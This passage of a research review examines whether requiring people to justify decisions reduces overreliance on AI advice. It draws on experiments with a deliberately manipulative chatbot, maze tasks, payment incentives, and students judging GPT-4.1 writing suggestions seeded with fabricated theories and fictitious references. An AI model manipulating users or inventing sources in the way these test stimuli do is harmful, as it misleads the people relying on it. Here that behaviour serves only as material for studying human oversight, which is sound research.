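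Participants left the last choice in each conversation, which followed the harmful suggestion, unanswered 54 times out of 300. The researchers counted these blanks as refusals to follow the chatbot, and the paper doesn't say which groups they came from. If typing 13 replies made people more likely to quit early, this rule made the reply group look better than it was. If more of the blanks came from the group with dismissible warnings, part of that group's advantage comes from how the blanks were counted.

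The blanks can't plausibly explain the main result, though. Each group faced 300 choices after manipulative messages, so the 18-point gap between the control group and the group with dismissible warnings is 54 choices. To produce that gap, all 54 blanks would have to come from people in the warned group who were about to follow the chatbot. The gap between the two kinds of warning is only 28 choices, so an uneven spread of blanks could explain a larger share of it.

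### Perfunctory replies

The survey model's explanation is that people typed whatever would close the box. At least some very likely did, since there were 13 warnings, replies had no minimum length and nothing was at stake.

Perfunctory replies would explain why requiring a reply added no benefit. They don't easily explain why it would make things worse, because typing "ok" takes about as little thought as clicking "dismiss", and the people who could click "dismiss" did well. There would have to be another cause, such as people becoming so irritated by the reply box that they stopped reading the warning above it. If the 9.3-point difference is just chance, however, perfunctory replies are enough to explain the result.

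### Attention used up by writing

The researchers suggest that a quick warning can change behavior without much thought, while writing a reply takes attention that people need to examine the chatbot's message. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not measure attention or mental effort.

Some related evidence comes from computer security. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) scanned people's brains while security warnings interrupted a memory task. Activity in a region involved in recalling facts was much lower than when people dealt with the warning alone, and the size of the drop predicted how often they disregarded the warning. When the warning came just after the task, activity was about the same as with the warning alone.

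Jenkins and colleagues showed that a main task can take attention away from a warning. In the chatbot experiment, both groups received their warnings at the same point, so the timing of the interruption can't explain a difference between them. For attention to explain one, writing the reply would have to be the competing task, which Jenkins and colleagues didn't test. The group that wrote an example of manipulation before the conversation did about as well as the group that only read the briefing. We would expect this if writing competes for attention, because that writing was over before the chatbot said anything, but we would also expect it if writing made no difference at any time.

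Typing doesn't always distract people from a warning. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) showed MTurk workers a request to install software. For some of them, the publisher was "Miicr0s0ft" instead of Microsoft. With an ordinary request, 61% installed the suspicious software, compared with 32% when people first had to retype the publisher's name with pasting disabled. Retyping barely affected installation of the genuine version (63% against 60%), so it made people more discerning, not just less willing to install software.

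In another of their experiments, people repeatedly dismissed the same pop-up for two and a half minutes, and then its text changed to tell them to press a different button. Only 14% obeyed the first time they saw the new text, compared with 73% of those who had to retype the text each time. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated this a year later in *Harder to Ignore?* with different amounts of repetition. More repetition cut the share who responded to a plain pop-up to a third, but it made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact with the changing text.

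The difference is probably that people have to look at "Miicr0s0ft" to retype it, but can answer a question about a chatbot's flattery without rereading the flattery. For the clerk, this suggests a box that asks for the date and amount on the receipt rather than her reason for paying. Filling it in would be slow (retyping was the slowest design Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested), and it would only help with errors that the date or amount could reveal.

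### Reasons written to defend a choice

Writing down a reason can also make someone more committed to a bad decision. If the clerk has already decided to pay a claim, she may fill the empty box with arguments for paying.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, showed when this is likely to happen. They asked 325 people to write down their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some wrote before stating their position and others afterwards. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to justify their views to another participant in a recorded conversation. Scorers rated the thoughts from 1 (one-sided) to 7 (weighing several considerations against each other).

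Tetlock and colleagues measured the complexity of people's thoughts. Among people who expected to face someone whose views they didn't know, complexity averaged 2.05 for those who wrote their thoughts before taking a position and 1.39 for those who wrote them after. Among people who thought they were anonymous, the order made no significant difference (1.56 and 1.64). Taking a position made people's thinking more one-sided only when they expected to defend it. The same expectation made people more self-critical when they hadn't yet taken a position, so a reason box may work differently before and after the clerk clicks "pay". The study didn't measure whether people's conclusions were any good.

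In the chatbot experiment, the people who had to write replies followed the chatbot more often than any other group when choosing between brands. The researchers raise a similar possibility, that forced reflection may have turned into rationalization. They didn't test this difference statistically, and it rests on two choices per person. The conditions were also wrong for the effect Tetlock and colleagues found, because participants apparently wrote their reply before making the choice, and they had no reason to expect that anyone would challenge them on it.

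Participants who had to reply to the warnings might still have made up their minds as soon as they read the chatbot's message. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice on a moral dilemma influenced people just as much without an argument as with one, although they found it more plausible with one. The paper suggests that people accept such advice first and look for a justification later. Someone who had already settled on the "boutique gem" could have used the reply to explain why it sounded nice.

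Giving reasons can worsen people's judgments when they haven't made up their minds. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that students who analyzed why they liked or disliked strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than students who just rated them. A second study, on choosing college courses, had a similar result. Their explanation is that analyzing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. For example, a hotel's charm may be easier to write about than its rating. But jam and courses are partly matters of taste, and a clerk checking a receipt against a rule is less likely to talk herself into the wrong answer.

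### What would separate these explanations

The tool's error rates were similar in the two groups, which rules out the possibility that it detected manipulation less well for the people who had to reply. The data can't distinguish between perfunctory replies, lost attention, rationalization and chance as explanations.

A good first step would be to read the replies. There should be around 380, since thirty people each answered about 13 warnings. Many replies of just "ok" would suggest perfunctory compliance, and arguments for the more expensive hotel would suggest rationalization. Distraction is harder to detect in the text, because a person can write a sensible reply to a warning and still forget to check the hotel's rating. Testing for it would take a larger experiment in which everyone sees the same warning, but some people reply before they choose and others reply afterwards.

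## Experiments that raised the reward for checking the AI

People who chose a worse hotel on the manipulative chatbot's advice lost nothing. By Krosnick's theory, a claims clerk should satisfice less than they did, because she loses something when she approves a bad payment. Researchers can't put an online participant's job at risk, but they can raise the stakes by paying more for right answers. None of the experiments that did this required people to write a reason, so they test the effect of stakes but not of a reasoning prompt.

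### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable flaw in human thinking. People can solve a task themselves, verify the AI's answer, or just accept it. They weigh the effort of solving or verifying against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. This is close to the theory of survey satisficing, but it puts more emphasis on the value of just accepting the answer.

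Put as a formula, which the paper itself doesn't do, the account says that the clerk will check a claim if:

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance that checking finds the error) × (loss avoided) > effort of checking

As an invented example, suppose the AI is wrong about 5% of claims, checking would find 60% of those errors, and the clerk would pay $10 to avoid the trouble a bad payment causes her. Checking a claim is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $10 = $0.30 to her. If she would pay $0.40 to avoid the effort of checking, she accepts the recommendation unchecked. If she would pay $20 instead of $10 to avoid the trouble, checking is worth $0.60, so she checks.

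But suppose the receipts are in a language she reads badly, and checking finds only 10% of the errors. With $20 at stake, checking is worth $0.10, and she wouldn't bother unless the loss exceeded $80. Raising the stakes that far could get her to check, but she would still miss nine errors out of ten.

The clerk doesn't know the true chance that the AI is wrong, so she also has to rely on her own estimate of it. If she believes the AI never makes mistakes, she won't check, no matter how large the loss from a mistake would be.

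### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 Prolific participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

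With no explanation, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes, where tracing a line was much quicker than finding the way alone. Written directions worked less well than highlighting on medium and hard mazes, and no better than no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue once it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong answers. The group was very small, but they had no bonus to make them more careful than anyone else.

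The study of rewards used the hardest mazes. Each of its 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The design implies eight mazes at each rate, so participants could earn up to $4 at the higher rate, doubling their basic payment of $4.

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn 50 cents, fifty times the lower bonus. The paper reports this effect as 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46) in the units of its statistical model, not in percentage points. Highlighting the route had a larger effect in the same study, at 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). If these units are log-odds, as seems likely, the higher bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5, and highlighting cut them by a factor of about 12.

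The last study measured how much money participants would give up to save effort. They chose repeatedly between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum, which changed each time, for a maze that also came with an explanation. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions. The difference was worth roughly 2 cents, more than the 1-cent bonus.

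The clerk probably won't experience stakes as these participants did. They could compare rewards of 50 cents and 1 cent within a few minutes, and the researchers chose this design because people judge rewards against a reference point. A salaried employee can't make that comparison. Vasconcelos acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that bonuses for correct decisions might not work in real workplaces, and described them as a proxy for other benefits, such as satisfaction in the work.

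### Bonuses when the advice is wrong

The largest improvement comes from a study that introduced rewards and immediate feedback together. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 450 Prolific participants reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, secretly set up to get some of the puzzles wrong. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of all its answers.

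The feedback could have produced much of this effect without the money. Someone who has just learned that the chatbot was wrong has a good reason to check its next answer, whatever the pay. Finance offices could give similar feedback only where errors come to light quickly, and an auditor may not find a duplicate taxi receipt for months.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied only the payment. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, on which the AI was nearly always wrong. In three of their five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

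| Experiment | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, stakes explained once | 10% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Advice on request, stakes repeated at every question | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| Advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 27% | 27% |

People who had the AI clearly did better when money was at stake. Where advice was optional, they also asked for it less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other). But even then, they got only about half to two-thirds as many answers right as people who had no AI. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from using a search engine.

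Saving effort can't fully explain the remaining errors. When the advice appeared automatically and money was at stake, people got 14% of the questions right, declined to answer 7%, and got about 79% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, while typing "I don't know" would have cost them nothing and taken almost no effort.

They seem to have believed the advice. In the experiment that asked about confidence, people with both the AI and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, although they were right only 17% of the time. In the formula's terms, they badly underestimated the chance that the AI was wrong, and a 10-cent penalty did little to correct this. Most workplace tools are far more accurate than this AI, which probably makes people even less likely to suspect a mistake.

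### When more money brings no better decisions

In other experiments, higher stakes changed behavior without improving decisions overall. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked MTurk workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Workers answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, as in one version of the meal experiment. The AI was wrong on about half the reviews.

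Of the 85 people in the main analysis, 40 expected a fixed payment. The other 45 believed that mistakes would reduce a bonus. On half of their reviews, each error took 80 cents off a possible $2, and on the other half it took 10 cents off a possible $1.

Overall accuracy was 49% with the bonus and 48% without it, although the paper's subtitle says that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making. The bonus group changed their minds more often after seeing the advice (16.3% of decisions against 11.6%). On high-stakes reviews, they were more likely than the fixed-payment group to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong. They were no better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and on low-stakes reviews they were worse. All these effects were tiny (about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1), and 85 people is a small sample for detecting effects of that size.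 In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict. Accuracy was 49% with and without the bonus, and the benefit on high-stakes reviews was no longer significant.

These participants did no better than chance at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. If they couldn't tell the reviews apart, a bonus could not help them tell good advice from bad. The payment scheme also gave guessers little reason to persist. Participants lost the entire high-stakes bonus after three errors, so someone guessing on all eight high-stakes reviews had only about a one-in-seven chance of keeping any of it.

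In one small experiment, higher stakes made overreliance worse. Johnson (2025), also titled *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 Prolific participants diagnose an invented bone disease from X-rays of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. One group believed the disease was mild and that a £1.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other believed it was life-threatening and that a £4.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. When using the AI, the high-stakes group spent longer on each image than the low-stakes group, but they accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses and were no more accurate overall.

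Both groups rated the diagnoses as very important (a median of 5 out of 5), so the life-threatening disease may not have felt more serious than the mild one. Johnson suggests that people who doubt their own judgment may defer to the AI under pressure, perhaps because this spreads the responsibility. The same could happen in the finance office if the clerk's manager forgives her for mistakes the AI recommended but not for mistakes she made by overruling it, because a higher penalty for errors would then give her more reason to follow the AI.

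*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found no significant benefit from a bonus. Unaided raters were 67.3% accurate without a bonus and 68.9% accurate with one. Among raters with AI assistance, a bonus did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance.

### A month's income for a right answer

These bonuses were all small, so people might have done better with much larger ones. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this without AI in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, and randomly offered each student about $1.30 or about $130 for a correct answer. The larger sum was more than the median student's monthly income.

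The students who could win a month's income spent 39% longer on each question, but on most problems this made no detectable difference to their answers. One such problem asked for the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, given that the disease is rare. On the abstract version of this kind of problem, about 11% of answers were roughly right with the small bonus, and the large bonus did not raise that share. The study was big enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the abstract problems, but not gains of up to 14 to 18 points on more familiar versions. Enke and colleagues had asked researchers for predictions, and those researchers expected performance to rise by about 25% between the two bonuses.

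Higher stakes did help with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, raising correct answers from 38% to about 48%. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. The correct answer is 5. A person who stops to test the obvious answer can see that it fails, but more time on the mammogram problem doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to combine the numbers. Enke and colleagues conclude that problems like the mammogram one call for "the right way of looking at the problem" more than for effort.

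This also helps explain why Shaw and Nave's incentives seemed to work so well, since their puzzles were adapted from the same test. If the pattern holds for AI advice, higher stakes should help the clerk catch a duplicate receipt, which she would recognise if she looked, but help much less with a tax exception she has never understood. Her experience may give her an advantage over the students, but a higher penalty for mistakes would not give a new colleague the same advantage.

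### Paying people to do the work themselves

An employer could reward independent work instead of right answers. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *When Thinking Pays Off* with 180 Prolific participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each, they could accept the AI's label or click "solve" and choose from 16 categories. One group earned 6p per correct answer, whether they accepted the label or solved the image themselves. Another earned 3p per correct answer, plus a 3p bonus if they had clicked "solve". A third also earned 3p, but could get a 6p bonus for solving when the AI was unsure.

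| | No bonus | Bonus for solving any image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Clicked "solve" but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses made people look far more independent of the AI. Some of those who clicked "solve" had presumably worked out the answer and agreed with the AI, but others wrote afterwards that they already agreed and clicked it to collect the money. This is perfunctory compliance, much like typing a token reason into a required text box. Counting how often people passed over the "accept" button would therefore have made the general bonus look very successful.

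The targeted bonus looks more promising. On images that people usually classify better than the AI, accuracy was 57.3% with the bonus and 49.9% with no bonus. The paper reports that this difference and the much smaller differences in overall accuracy are statistically significant, but its weighted tests probably overstate the certainty. The overall differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with groups of 60, differences that small would normally be well within the range expected by chance.

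### What a reason box adds to the choice

Holstein and colleagues also give a formal rule for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer instead of working one out:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is what avoiding the effort is worth to the person, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer pays 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort is worth 1p. The last term is then 1/6, so the person should accept the AI's answer even if the AI is up to about 17 percentage points less likely to be right than they are. This margin shrinks as the reward or penalty grows.

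If the tool requires a reason but accepts "ok", typing it takes the user the same effort whether she accepts the AI's answer or does the work herself, so that effort cancels out and leaves the rule unchanged. This is an inference from the cost-benefit model that none of these papers tested.

The table applies the inference to the clerk, using the same invented numbers as before: a 5% error rate, a 60% chance of finding an error, a $10 loss and checking effort valued at $0.40. Without checking, her expected loss is $0.50 per claim. Checking reduces it to $0.20 but adds $0.40 in effort. Typing costs $0.05.

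| Prompt | Cost of accepting unchecked | Cost of checking | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | $0.60 | Accept |
| Reason box that accepts filler | $0.55 | $0.65 | Accept |
| Reason box with an expected penalty of $0.20 for filler | $0.75 | $0.65 | Check |
| Box for details that take $0.25 of effort to find on the receipt | $0.80 | $0.65 | Check |

The penalty works only if clerks who check the AI write a real reason and those who skip the check can't fake one. If a clerk checks but types only "see receipt", she is penalized too, and checking no longer gives her an advantage. A clerk who doesn't check may escape the penalty by pasting in a paragraph from a chatbot. Colleagues with access to the reasons might spot either problem if they read them.

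The box in the last row works differently because finding the details is part of checking. A clerk who has filled it in has already spent $0.25 of the $0.40 that a full check costs. Finishing the check costs her only $0.15 more and saves an expected $0.30. Writing a reason could have the same effect if she has to read the receipt to write it. A compulsory delay can also have this effect, because she can check the claim while she waits.

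Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance by increasing the effort of relying on the AI. By this reasoning, a prompt has to make relying on the AI take more effort than checking it, which a box that accepts filler does not do. This applies only if the clerk is weighing effort. If she accepts recommendations out of habit, even typing "ok" might be enough to interrupt the habit.

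## Students made to justify each AI writing suggestion

Under the cost-benefit argument, a reason box that accepts filler should change decisions only if people have been accepting the AI's advice out of habit. Tao and colleagues ran the most direct test of such a box so far. University students decided which AI suggestions to use when revising their own writing, and some had to write a reason for each decision. Those students accepted far fewer bad suggestions than the others and no fewer good ones, although many of their reasons had little substance.

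The students resembled survey respondents less than the paid online participants did. They were revising their own proposals on a subject they were studying, and the AI would rewrite their text using the suggestions they accepted. But the exercise was anonymous and ungraded, so a careless decision had little consequence for them.

### The class activity

The experiment took place in an American data science course focused on education, for advanced undergraduates and master's students. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching and explained how they would test their position with data. The proposals averaged 359 words.

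The language model GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each proposal, with one sound suggestion and one deliberately flawed one for each of four aspects.

| Aspect | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Accurate, relevant theory to support the hypothesis | Invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references (fabrication) |
| Data | Useful details about data collection | A data source irrelevant to the proposal (decontextualization) |
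| Analysis | A feasible improvement to the method | An illogical interpretation of possible results (invalid inference) |
| Writing | A fix for a real problem with clarity, organization or grammar | A structure that puts the hypothesis after a long background section (genre mismatch) |

Students saw all eight suggestions at once, in the same order, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. One of the researchers checked 152 suggestions and found that 147 matched the design. The other five were meant to be sound but had a fault, such as an overstated claim, so students who rejected a "sound" suggestion were occasionally right.

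The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. One group accepted or rejected each of eight suggestions and wrote a brief reason each time. Another made the same decisions just by clicking. The main comparison is between these two groups, which had 64 and 65 students.

The third group, with 62 students in the analysis, used something closer to a commercial writing assistant. They could accept all the suggestions, reject all of them, or accept some. Students who chose "some" were meant to be able to pick several suggestions, but a configuration error allowed only one. The initial choice between all, none and some is still valid, so this group's data show how often students accepted everything at once, but not which suggestions those who chose "some" would have picked.

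### Better decisions with a reason

| | Clicks only | Clicks and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

If accepting a sound suggestion and rejecting a flawed one both count as correct, students made about 4.6 correct decisions out of eight when they only clicked and 5.8 when they also gave reasons. Accepting every suggestion would have given them four. In the meal experiment, forcing designs seemed to make people accept less good advice as well as less bad advice, which nearly canceled the benefit. Here, acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly instead, though the rise was not statistically significant.

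The main statistical result is an odds ratio of 0.18, which is easy to misread. The odds of acceptance are the number of acceptances for every rejection. For flawed suggestions, the odds were about 1.9 when students only clicked and 0.7 when they also had to give a reason, a factor of about 0.37. For sound suggestions, the odds rose from about 4.3 to 6.1, a factor of about 1.4. Dividing 0.37 by 1.4 gives 0.26, which measures how differently the requirement affected the two kinds of suggestion. If it had lowered the odds by the same factor for both, the result would have been 1.

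The published figure is 0.18 rather than 0.26 mainly because the statistical model estimates the effect for an individual student, after allowing for some students accepting more suggestions of every kind. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.36, well below 1. Acceptance of flawed suggestions fell from 65% to 41%, a drop of a little over a third, so 0.18 does not mean an 82% drop.

Acceptance fell significantly for each of the four flawed suggestions, so the result doesn't depend on one especially bad piece of advice. The share of students who accepted every suggestion was 30.8% without the requirement and 15.6% with it, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = .068). The researchers used a cautious version of the test, and without its correction the p-value would be about .04. The requirement probably reduced the share who accepted everything, but the size of the reduction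 is very uncertain.

Students who accepted everything account for only part of the improvement. Among those who rejected at least one suggestion, the published percentages imply that students who only had to click accepted about 49% of flawed suggestions and 73% of sound ones, while students who had to give reasons accepted about 30% and 83%. These figures are rough, and the students remaining in each group may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that having to give a reason also helped students who were already selective.

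### Eight clicks instead of one

Requiring a reason also removes the button that accepts everything at once, but the experiment gives some evidence that removing the button alone does not reduce careless acceptance. Students in the clicks-only group had no such button either, yet 30.8% of them accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32.3% of the group that had one. Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to help, but they concluded that asking for reasons, rather than adding clicks, improves decisions.

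The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is limited. With groups this small, separate decisions could have lowered wholesale acceptance by as much as 18 points or raised it by as much as 15. The configuration error makes it impossible to tell whether separate decisions helped the students who rejected at least one suggestion. The safest conclusion is that requiring eight clicks does little to deter someone who wants to accept everything.

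Extra effort matters more when only one of the choices requires it. In the experiment where 2,784 people checked AI-extracted emissions figures, they were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the classroom, accepting and rejecting a suggestion took one click each, so the extra clicks didn't favor either choice.

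Students who accepted every suggestion were also faster. In the group that only clicked, their median time for all eight decisions was 53 seconds, less than seven seconds per suggestion, compared with 121 seconds for other students. In the group that wrote reasons, the median was 123 seconds for students who accepted everything and 297 seconds for the others.

Students who accepted every suggestion and typed reasons therefore took about as long as selective students who only clicked. Those who typed reasons presumably spent much of their time typing. A manager timing clerks to find careless ones would have to compare people using the same form, because two minutes could be spent reading carefully on one form and typing filler on another.

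### What the students wrote

The researchers analyzed the 256 reasons that students gave for accepting or rejecting flawed suggestions. They left out reasons about sound suggestions, because whether a sound suggestion was useful depended partly on the student's aims. One researcher, who knew what the flaws were, sorted most of the reasons. She first read them without the drafts or suggestions, to avoid crediting students with noticing a flaw they hadn't mentioned.

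Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often gave a vague endorsement, such as "it's reasonable" (15 for the illogical interpretation and 13 for the unsuitable structure). Others applied a general rule without checking whether it fit the case. One accepted the fabricated theory because "extra evidence always nice".

Some students repeated the AI's own argument. Seven accepted the unsuitable structure for its promised benefits, such as better flow or readability, without asking whether it suited a proposal. Krosnick's account of strong satisficing would predict this kind of borrowing.

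The reasons students gave for rejecting suggestions also varied in quality. Twenty-two students identified the faulty logic in the interpretation of results. But for many rejections, students said only that the suggestion was unnecessary, and some wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion.

Students could also reject a flawed suggestion without noticing what was wrong with it. Twenty-four rejected the fabricated theory because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned a factual problem. Some had tried to verify the theory or its source, some had compared it with what they knew about learning, and others just doubted it.

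Irrelevance is a good reason to leave out a theory, whether or not the theory exists. Contradicting the student's argument is a worse reason, because academic writers are supposed to address opposing evidence. A student who rejects a fabricated theory because it contradicts their argument may reject a real one next time. Rejecting the fabricated theory still counts as a correct decision in the experiment, so the improvement in decisions may overstate how much better students became at recognizing bad advice.

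### Thin reasons and good decisions

The students arguably showed most of the predicted signs of satisficing. They wrote vague phrases, reused them and borrowed the AI's reasoning. Ten of the 64 carelessly accepted all eight suggestions even though they had to explain each decision, and their reasons were typically short and superficial.

This account fits less well for the students who wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion, because they correctly rejected all four. Perhaps they judged each suggestion carefully but didn't feel like explaining themselves. They may also have rejected good suggestions with the same phrase, but the paper doesn't report whether they did. Either way, a check for repeated phrases would flag them along with the students who repeated a phrase while accepting everything.

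The survey satisficing model therefore predicted well what many students would write, but the sceptic was wrong to infer that requiring a justification would do no good. A student about to accept a suggestion containing an invented theory might see the empty justification box and realise that she doesn't know whether the theory is true, even if she then types only three words.

The researchers didn't check whether students who gave better reasons also made more correct decisions, so a conscientious minority could have produced much of the benefit. For example, if half the students had ignored the requirement and still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, the other half would have had to accept only 17% to bring the average down to 41%, which would be a large but possible effect.

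The result also fits poorly with Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account, because students could enter filler in the box. They may have felt that they ought to give a sensible reason even though nobody enforced it, or the box may have interrupted a habit of accepting suggestions.

### Why giving a reason might help

Tao and colleagues compare the requirement to self-explanation, a teaching technique in which learners explain material to themselves. For example, a student reading a worked solution to an equation might try to say why each step follows from the last and discover that she can't explain the third step. Asking her why she accepts an AI suggestion could expose a similar gap.

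Self-explanation improves learning, but how much depends on what the prompt asks for. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers, breaks down the results of a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. Prompts to justify something improved learning by 0.42 standard deviations (20 studies), compared with 0.68 for prompts to explain (12 studies) and 0.87 for prompts to conceptualize (13 studies). The studies also differed in other ways, so the type of prompt may not account for the whole difference, but asking for a justification doesn't look like the most effective option.

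The benefits may also be harder to obtain in ordinary classes. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017), a meta-analysis, found that prompts led to small to moderate gains on immediate tests, but found much less evidence that the gains lasted or occurred reliably in classrooms. The immediate gains were larger when learners had help producing good explanations. All this research measured learning, and a prompt could help someone reject a bad suggestion without teaching her anything lasting.

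Self-explanation prompts can hinder learning when the material contains mistakes, as *Worked examples with errors*, a study of teachers' diagnostic skills, describes. But *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) cites experiments in which incorrect examples improved understanding, especially when prompts directed attention to their critical features. It suggests asking students to find the first invalid step in an AI's solution, say why it fails and propose a correction. For a fabricated theory, the equivalent prompt would ask whether the cited source exists, which is harder to answer with "it's reasonable".

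Tao and colleagues recommend adding broader, metacognitive prompts, which ask people to monitor their own thinking. They cite *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025), which studied 40 university students using an AI search tool. The prompts led students to explore more topics and ask more follow-up questions, but the study examined how students searched, not whether they rejected bad advice. In Clearing House Unterricht's figures, metacognitive prompts had the smallest average effect of any kind of prompt (0.19), and it was not statistically significant. Only three studies tested them, so they may still work, but a specific factual check seems better to try first.

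### Extra time and suspicion

Students who had to write justifications spent longer with the suggestions in front of them, and that extra time, rather than self-explanation, may have improved their decisions. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They propose adding a group that writes something equally long but unrelated to the quality of the suggestions.

McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), in *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, compared self-explanation with additional practice, because students who explain things to themselves might have learned as much by spending the time on more exercises. Similarly, if a reason box helps the finance office only because it adds time, a short delay before the clerk can submit a claim might work as well and save her the typing.

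Being asked for reasons might also have made students suspect that some of the suggestions were bad. The researchers reply that suspicious students would have rejected more of the sound suggestions too, and these students didn't. That is evidence against blanket distrust, but suspicion could instead have made students read more closely, which would produce exactly the pattern in the data. A benefit that came from suspicion would also fade sooner. A student who sees the box once may take it as a hint, but a clerk who sees it on every claim will soon learn that it has nothing to do with the particular claim.

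### Students who already know the subject

Some students recognized the fabricated theory because they knew the real ones. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring reasons will mostly help people who are already well prepared, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. They couldn't check this because the exercise was anonymous and included no test of prior knowledge.

Krosnick's formula implies the opposite, that more motivation should reduce satisficing most among people with low ability. If difficulty and motivation are both 1, doubling motivation lowers predicted satisficing from 1 to 0.5 for a person with an ability of 1, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 for a person with an ability of 2. However, the formula predicts how thoroughly people think, not whether they reach the right answer. A student who knows nothing about learning theory could think much harder about a made-up theory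 and still find it convincing.

Related research gives this worry some support. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that incorrect solutions can help advanced learners but may overwhelm novices who don't get help such as highlighted errors. Those findings are about learning from mistakes, though, and rejecting a mistake may require less knowledge than learning from it.

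Whether requiring a reason helps also depends on the flaw in the suggestion. Students can look up a citation without knowing the field, and some apparently did, but they can't look up whether a data source suits their own proposal. In the finance office, a reason box might prompt an experienced clerk to use what she knows about duplicate receipts, while a new colleague might just write a plausible reason for paying.

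### Fewer errors and more decisions

Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally get from a current AI. The researchers chose this proportion to detect an effect in one session, and they warn against treating the acceptance rates as estimates of everyday behavior.

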